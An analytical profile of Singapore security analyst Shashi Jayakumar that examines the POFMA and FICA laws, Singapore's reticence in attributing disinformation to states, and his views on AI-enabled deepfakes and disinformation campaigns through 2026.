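Under POFMA, any minister can act against a false statement of fact, rather than opinion, that has reached people in Singapore, if the minister considers action to be in the public interest. The minister instructs a government office, which orders the author to publish a correction or take the statement down. If that fails, the office can order the platform to show the correction or block the content. A recipient who objects must first ask the minister to reconsider and can then appeal to the High Court. The court can overturn the order if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, but in such an appeal it doesn't decide whether the order was in the public interest.

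In November 2019 Alex Tan, who ran the States Times Review website from Australia, claimed on Facebook that Singapore had arrested a whistleblower. The government said it had arrested nobody, and on 28 November it ordered Tan to add a correction to the post. He refused, and the next day the government ordered Facebook to add one. Facebook left the post up and told users in Singapore, in an attached notice, that the government considered it false.

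POFMA covers false statements, but disinformation can mislead without them. Jayakumar had pointed this out before the law existed. In his 2018 evidence he wrote that the people behind disinformation were learning to tell "fewer lies and more truth", relying on slant and insinuation. In 2019 he edited an essay collection with Norman Vasu and Benjamin Ang titled *DRUMS*, short for distortions, rumours, untruths, misinformation and smears. Distortions and smears need not contain false statements. He, Ang and Nur Diyanah Binte Anwar edited a second collection, *Disinformation and Fake News*, the following year.

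The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act (FICA) fills the gap by focusing on who is behind the content rather than whether it is false. Jayakumar dated it to 2019 in his 2025 talk, but Parliament passed it in October 2021. He may have been thinking of a September 2019 RSIS conference where Shanmugam argued for such a law, as Lim reported in *Singapore needs laws to tackle foreign interference in domestic matters* (2019).

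FICA lets the home affairs minister act if he suspects that someone is publishing material online on behalf of a foreign principal and thinks action is in the public interest. He can act before a campaign starts. He can order platforms to hand over technical information, block content or stop accounts from reaching users in Singapore. Appeals go to a tribunal chaired by a judge, and the ordinary courts can review only whether the authorities followed the correct procedure. A separate part of the Act requires "politically significant persons", such as members of parliament, to declare certain foreign links.

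The government first used the powers against online campaigns in July 2024. It ordered five platforms to block 95 accounts that it linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. The accounts had alleged that a foreign power was behind the choice of Singapore's new prime minister.

### The objections

Opponents of the two laws have mostly argued that existing laws were enough, or that the new ones give ministers too much power. The women's rights group AWARE took the first view in *No new restrictions needed*, a submission by its director, Corinna Lim. Ben Nimmo, a disinformation researcher, told the committee he was wary of letting politicians anywhere order platforms to change content, because governments hostile to democracy would follow the precedent. Eugene Tan, a law professor, called for judicial oversight and pointed out that a government may itself spread disinformation (SMU,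 2018).

The committee replied that courts decide what is false all the time, and that falsehoods damage the democratic debate that free speech exists to protect. That answers the complaint that nobody can define a falsehood, but it is a much weaker answer to the complaint about power. Under POFMA a minister makes the first decision, often about a critic, and the critic has to comply while appealing. The first four orders went to Tan, two opposition politicians and an opposition party. A minister told Parliament that this was a coincidence. Even if it was, the law gives the government's opponents no equivalent power to correct the government.

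Another problem with FICA is that foreign messages and sincere local opinion can be hard to tell apart. The government says the Act doesn't apply to Singaporeans expressing their own views. Kirsten Han, in her newsletter We, The Citizens, called the Act overly broad and open to abuse, and noted that many who echo a foreign government's line are ordinary people responding to their own experience.

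After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to impose sanctions on Russia. Jayakumar recalls that foreign-linked accounts, mainly on TikTok, then mocked "puny Singapore" for standing up to Vladimir Putin. He also says that many Singaporeans themselves disagreed with the decision and asked why a small country should invite retaliation. He thinks the government learned from this that it could no longer leave foreign policy to an elite and had to explain its decisions in plain terms.

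The government did not use FICA against these messages, though his talk might leave the impression that it did. The law's powers against online campaigns took effect only on 7 July 2022, and that August the ministry said it had neither used them nor detected a hostile campaign since that date, according to The Sunday Times' *Singapore's battle against disinformation and foreign influence bids*. Jayakumar's own lesson from 2022 seems right. If much of the disagreement was sincere, blocking accounts would have done little about it.

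### Where Jayakumar stands

Jayakumar supports regulating social media platforms. In *Foreign Interference* (2021), an interview the Ministry of Home Affairs published ten days after introducing the FICA bill, he called it "crazy" that the companies had argued their own standards were enough and national law need not constrain them. He gave the interview in 2019 and updated it for publication, so it served partly to make the case for the bill. He had warned about overreach in 2018, but he did not explain in either the interview or the 2025 talk what would count as overreach under these laws.

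Jayakumar has always thought that law is only part of the answer. In 2018 he asked whether Singapore needed "more real-world interventions", citing a national consultation that had brought together people with different opinions. In the second part of the ministry's interview he spoke of "preserving the commons", meaning what all Singaporeans subscribe to. By 2025 he had begun a project to test the criticism that Singapore's government makes a law for every problem. He set out its laws alongside its other institutions, and came to put more weight on social cohesion. *Disinformation, influence, and hybrid threats* (Jayakumar, 2024) also covers legal and non-legal measures.

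He is concerned that the middle ground in Singapore is hollowing out over race, identity, privilege and class envy, a problem that correction notices can't fix. He wants more of the discussions, often organised by voluntary groups, in which young people argue about subjects such as Gaza without necessarily agreeing. He told his audience that sometimes the hardest thing for a policymaker is "to do nothing and to let go".

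This is good advice, but it partly conflicts with the laws he supports. People will argue openly only if they are confident that a mistake won't bring an official order. Jayakumar observes that Singaporeans now discuss subjects that were off limits 20 or 25 years ago, which suggests that the laws have not stopped them. He doesn't consider whether they would talk even more freely without POFMA.

### Naming the culprit

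Singapore rarely says which state is behind an attack. To illustrate this, Jayakumar searched the Select Committee's report and counted 38 mentions of Russia and none of China. He joked that the Russian ambassador ought to be offended, since the report made Russia look like the region's main source of disinformation, and added that "it's not".

The report's executive summary never mentions China, which is consistent with his count. It uses the word "Russian" only once, which offers less support for his count of 38 for Russia. The committee was reticent about Russia as well as China. The summary attributes the $100,000 of Facebook advertisements in the 2016 American election to "foreign actors", although Facebook had already traced them to a Russian company.

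The number of times a country is named also does not reliably show what the committee believed. Most of the witnesses on 15 March came from countries that Russia had targeted, such as Ukraine and Latvia, so a full account of their evidence had to mention Russia often. The following day the committee heard two RSIS researchers in private on how information warfare "can and has been used against Singapore", according to Parliament of Singapore's *Summary of Evidence* (2018). It closed those sessions for reasons of national security and international relations. Any discussion of China would most likely have taken place there.

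Jayakumar gives several reasons for the reticence. Attackers hide their tracks, so proof is difficult. But he has the strong sense that in some major cases, including SingHealth, the government knew who was responsible, and that the difficulty was Singapore's usually very friendly relationship with the culprit, a large state. A government in that position can privately tell the other side that it has been caught and should not do it again.

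Western colleagues at conferences on hybrid threats complain to Jayakumar that Singapore will "never call out the Chinese". He replies that they don't appreciate how difficult its position is, and that "everyone's doing it". His example is a secret Pentagon campaign during the pandemic to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines, which he thinks may have caused deaths. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but American misconduct is no reason to keep Singaporeans from knowing about China's.

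The stronger objection comes from Jayakumar's own evidence in 2018, when he urged the government to take citizens into its confidence and lay out the threat clearly. Preparing people for appeals to their loyalty to another country is hard without naming the country. The government's educational material avoids this problem by using examples from abroad. SG101's *NE Insights on Countering Foreign Interference* names China as the state behind a campaign in Canada and the United States as the state behind one in the Philippines.

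In June 2026, officials blocked 14 online posts that attacked Singapore's Indian community. *The Straits Times* reported that the posts likely came from a China-based platform. If that was the official wording, it was more open than the committee had been in 2018, but it did not accuse the Chinese government. Zachariah, in *Disinformation campaigns out of China* (2026), attributed such posts to independent content creators in China and said they were probably not state-sanctioned. The consultant Nicholas Fang, in *Threat of influence operations in Singapore is undefined but ever present* (2026), thought their origins and motive were hard to determine.

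The target was much as Jayakumar had predicted in 2018, but he had expected a state to be responsible. The case also suggests that Singapore's reticence applies to fewer cases than his Western colleagues suppose. In 2024 the government named Guo Wengui, a private individual and an enemy of Beijing, and in 2026 there was apparently no state to accuse. Jayakumar says Singapore avoids publicly blaming friendly governments, and neither case required it to do so.

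## Consultancy, diplomacy and AI, 2023 to 2026

Jayakumar left RSIS on 31 July 2023 to start SJK Geostrategic Advisory. His speaker biography, published by the National Press Foundation, calls the firm a "boutique security and political risk consultancy". The biography lists much the same subjects he covered at CENS, along with geopolitics and Southeast Asian politics, but names no clients. No reliable source documents a SAFE Centre or any role for Jayakumar in one, and the biographies from 2025 name only the consultancy as his place of work.

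Jayakumar's talk to the National Press Foundation in June 2025, just after the United States joined Israel's war on Iran, gives some idea of the political risks he now assesses. A Thai journalist asked whether terrorism would follow. Jayakumar thought that Iran, with its allies in the Middle East weakened, might turn to any operatives it still had in Southeast Asia. He said that in the 1990s, people linked to Hezbollah or Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used Singapore and southern Malaysia to watch American naval targets. He did not claim to know of any operatives there now.

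He still speaks at conferences on disinformation. The week before the talk, he attended the annual meeting of NATO's centre of excellence for strategic communications in Riga. He wanted to present Singapore's experience because Southeast Asia gets much less attention than Russia's operations in Europe.

### Posts for the government

Jayakumar's longest diplomatic job began while he was still a civil servant. From 2016 to 2018 he was Singapore's alternate representative on the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights. He then served two terms as representative, from 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2024 (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Appointment of Singapore's Representatives to the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights*, 2022). He therefore held the post for 17 months after leaving RSIS.

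ASEAN set up the commission in 2009 to promote and protect human rights. Its members answer to the governments that appoint them and decide by consensus, so any government can block criticism of itself. Jayakumar said much of his work there concerned terrorism and the social cohesion that might prevent it. He has defended Singapore's detention of suspects without trial, which human rights groups generally oppose. That view is compatible with representing a government on the commission, but holding the post is not evidence of independence on such questions.

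In 2024, his last year on the commission, Singapore hosted a dialogue on disinformation between the commission and the European Union. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Appointment of Singapore's Representatives to the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights* (2025) mentions the event but not his role in it. He has modest expectations of such meetings. When the Thai journalist asked whether ASEAN had done enough about terrorism, he replied that discussion had to continue, but that attacks are quite often stopped when two countries' agencies share operational information.

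He is more enthusiastic about Singapore's diplomacy on cyber security. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group failed to agree in 2017. In 2018, at a meeting of its ministers in Singapore, ASEAN became the first regional group to subscribe to the norms in principle. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the United Nations, later chaired a second process, open to all member states. Jayakumar thinks Singapore has had more influence than its size would suggest and gets little credit for it.

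He did not discuss how the norms fit with Singapore's reluctance to name attackers. A norm restrains a state only if breaking it has consequences, and a public accusation is one of the few penalties a small country can impose. A private warning may work on one offender, but it doesn't help the other countries that rely on the norm.

On 29 April 2025 the government appointed Jayakumar non-resident ambassador to Cuba. A non-resident ambassador lives in Singapore and travels to the other country when needed, and Singapore often gives these posts to people from outside its foreign service. The Foreign Ministry's *Appointment of Non-Resident Ambassador to the Republic of Cuba* (2025) also announced that Ernest Kan, an accountant with his own consultancy, would represent Singapore in Kenya. The ministry did not explain why it chose Jayakumar for Cuba, and none of his main publications is about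 Latin America. He had also joined the National Museum's advisory board in 2022 and, in 2024, an academic panel that advises Defence Collective Singapore, which runs military museums.

Jayakumar has held government appointments almost continuously since he joined the civil service in 2002. He gave his views on AI two months after the Cuban appointment, so they come from a well-informed friend of the government, but he was not speaking for it. He said he didn't know the government's position on what the social media platforms should do.

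### AI in the hands of attackers

Jayakumar's fullest recorded comments on AI take up about four minutes of the June 2025 talk, in reply to a question about whether institutions would work with law enforcement. He gave only a few examples and did not develop the comments into a full position.

His first point was that well-resourced hacking groups, of the kind that work for states, were adding AI to their existing methods. A group trying to undermine Singapore might combine cyber attacks, disinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people. He also mentioned deepfakes in which the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and his predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, appeared to sell products. He thought a criminal syndicate was probably behind the recent one of Wong. A video of Lee that circulated on Facebook in December 2023 seemed to show him promoting an investment platform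 designed by Elon Musk, according to GovInsider's *Singapore launches Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS)*.

Jayakumar's main claim was that generative AI had brought about a "democratization" for people with fewer resources. He said that people without much technical ability could use it for phishing or to automate disinformation on a large scale, either now or "in the not too distant future". The forecast is cautious because it gives no date by which it could be proved wrong.

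The clearest case since then supports the part about disinformation. In July 2026, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* that an investigation had found about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, with over 3 million views in total. Without AI, anyone who wanted women to present these claims on camera would have had to find real women willing to do it. The case is weaker evidence about skill, because an experienced team could have used AI just to save money.

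Other assessments from around this time match Jayakumar's on scale. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026), a briefing from an American security research organisation, describes states and other groups using AI to mass-produce content and spread it through automated accounts. It also reports that chatbots occasionally give users links to material from foreign information operations, a problem he had not raised. The abstract for *CENS closed door roundtable*, from his former centre at RSIS, adds that AI can personalise propaganda for particular audiences. Jayakumar had worried about individual targeting in 2018, and AI makes it cheaper to write a different message for each person.

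### The campaigns of October 2026

A larger case came to light in October 2026. CNA's *Coordinated disinformation campaigns target Singapore over Indonesia markets and made-up meeting* (2026) reported close to 400 posts with nearly 12 million views. Some falsely tied Singapore to a collapse in Indonesia's stock market, and others were about a made-up secret meeting with Singapore's ambassador to Indonesia. CNA's later *Why Singapore is a prime target for disinformation campaigns* (2026) called this the latest of several cases its fact-checking team had investigated.

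Some of the accounts appeared to be working together, but CNA's team did not identify who ran them, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Cites Open Economy, Connectivity as Risks for Foreign Interference* (2026). The posts appeared on five platforms. Nicholas Fang, the consultant who had commented on the threat earlier in the year, said nobody could confirm who directed the accounts or why (EconoTimes, *Singapore Researcher Urges Stronger Focus on Information Resilience*, 2026).

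CNA's headline findings were about false claims and coordinated accounts. They don't establish what part AI played, if any, so the campaigns aren't evidence for or against what Jayakumar said about it.

The October posts are still a useful comparison with the TikTok videos. They averaged about 30,000 views each, and the videos about 6,000. The comparison is rough, because the platforms differ and a few posts may account for most of the views, but it suggests that producing more content isn't enough to win a larger audience. A campaign also needs a story that people want to pass on. AI may help write that story, but it can't create the events behind it. The October posts could draw on a market collapse in which many Indonesians had lost money.

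The October case also differs from the attempts to divide Singaporeans that Jayakumar had warned about since 2018, because claims that Singapore was involved in Indonesian losses seem more likely to turn Indonesians against Singapore. He had also foreseen campaigns by neighbouring states, but there is no public evidence that a state was responsible here. If the posts did damage relations, social cohesion in Singapore would be little help. A quick and credible denial in Indonesia, preferably from Indonesians, would be a better remedy.

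### Catching up

Jayakumar said that AI was always helping the defenders too, "but we always seem to be playing catch up". Singapore's agencies responsible for strategic communications had made major advances with AI, mostly without publicity. They were testing tools that summarise news reports and, in simulated crises, write first drafts of press releases. Government-funded university projects were developing fact-checking tools, and the government already used AI internally for a first pass at work that analysts once did.

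Most of these uses save officials time, and only the fact-checking tools deal directly with false content. The Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, a state-funded body launched in 2024, is closer to what he was asking for. According to GovInsider, it researches ways to counter deepfakes and disinformation, and engineers turn the results into tools for government and business.

The 2026 cases are consistent with his view that defenders are behind. The posts and videos had received about 15 million views by the time CNA published its two investigations. But these cases are a biased sample, because a campaign that a platform or an agency stopped early would not have made the news. Better software may not close the gap. Someone can invent a secret meeting in seconds, while a government that wants to deny it has to find out what its ambassador was doing, and AI speeds up only part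 of that work.

### If the platforms stop checking

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Jayakumar told the journalists he was "alarmed" by the platforms' retreat from fact-checking, though he acknowledged that Americans in the room might disagree. Ara Eugenio, of AFP's fact-checking team in Manila, said fact-checkers in the region were more vulnerable than those in Europe, where governments were passing laws to keep such programmes going. Jayakumar replied that it would be "disastrous" if the retreat reached Southeast Asia.

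His concern is reasonable even for Singapore, where POFMA and FICA let ministers compel platforms to act. Officials can issue orders only about content that someone has noticed, and a platform's own systems handle many posts that no official will ever see. Countries in the region with weaker laws or fewer fact-checkers would have less to fall back on.

"Disastrous" is harder to justify, because Jayakumar did not separate fact-checking from other moderation. Meta said it would still actively look for terrorism, fraud and scams, which should include videos of a prime minister selling fake investments. The greater loss would be in checking political falsehoods that break no law. The 2026 cases don't yet show the effect of that loss. The videos with AI-generated presenters were on TikTok, so Meta's decision can't explain them, and the October posts appeared on five platforms.

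Jayakumar wondered whether Singapore would respond with more takedown orders or with laws that had "sharper teeth". Singapore had just held an election, in May 2025, during which the government acknowledged foreign attempts to influence voters and ordered Meta to block Facebook posts by two Malaysian politicians and a former Singaporean. All three had posted under their own names, so this was old-fashioned interference, and existing law was enough to deal with it.

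Singapore has since given itself stronger powers over other online harms, but not because of Meta. Before Jayakumar spoke, the government had already announced an Online Safety Commission to help victims of cyberbullying, deepfakes and the sharing of intimate images without consent, according to The Star's *Singapore's new online harms support centre to begin operation in 2026* (2025). Petir's *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026), from the ruling party's website, explains that the commission can have harmful content disabled or restrict the account of the person responsible. These powers would help a woman whose face someone had put into a pornographic video, but they are much less suited to a campaign about the Indonesian stock market, which may have no individual victim to complain.

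He also described efforts that don't depend on the platforms. The information ministry and the National Library Board run a campaign called "Sure Anot" (roughly, "Are you sure?"), which encourages people to check what they have heard. Volunteers run fact-checking services on WhatsApp, including one that undergraduates started as a side project. He noted that students tend to lose interest when they graduate and that others then have to take over. This makes volunteer services, though useful, a fragile substitute for a programme funded by a large company.

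### Ethics in schools

Jayakumar's one recommendation for education was that schools teach the ethics of using AI. He said Singapore's schools already taught online safety and media literacy to some degree, but pupils also needed an early sense of what was acceptable.

His example came from the previous day's news. Students at Nanyang Technological University had received a failing mark for an assignment after a clear warning not to use generative AI. Their work cited sources that did not exist. Jayakumar was struck that, judging by the reports, the students were convinced they had done nothing wrong.

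The example doesn't quite prove his point. Students may be sure of their innocence because they dispute what happened, or because they don't think the ban covered the tool they used. In the second case, they need clearer rules more than lessons in ethics. The invented references show a different failing: nobody checked the output. Officials who let AI draft a press release in a crisis could make the same mistake.

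Politicians have since taken up the subject. Petir reported in March 2026 that the PAP members of parliament Christopher de Souza and Sharael Taha had called for the ethical use of AI, with stronger safeguards and accountability. De Souza wanted to prevent harms including scams and deepfake pornography. Lessons in school might stop a teenager from making a fake nude picture of a classmate as a joke, but they will do little about criminal syndicates, whose members already know that fraud is wrong.

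### Questions he has left open

Kimberley Kao of the *Wall Street Journal* asked Jayakumar whether AI had made it harder to establish who was behind an attack. He said, "I'm not a technical person", and instead discussed the political reasons for not naming a culprit. The technical question still matters to his argument because he thinks Singapore has sometimes chosen to stay silent. If AI removes clues such as clumsy translation or repeated wording, governments will more often stay silent because they don't know who was responsible, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a silence is deliberate.

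His recorded remarks on AI are all about how people use it. He does not appear to have taken a public position on alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), the risk that humans could lose control of such systems, or how governments should regulate the most advanced models.
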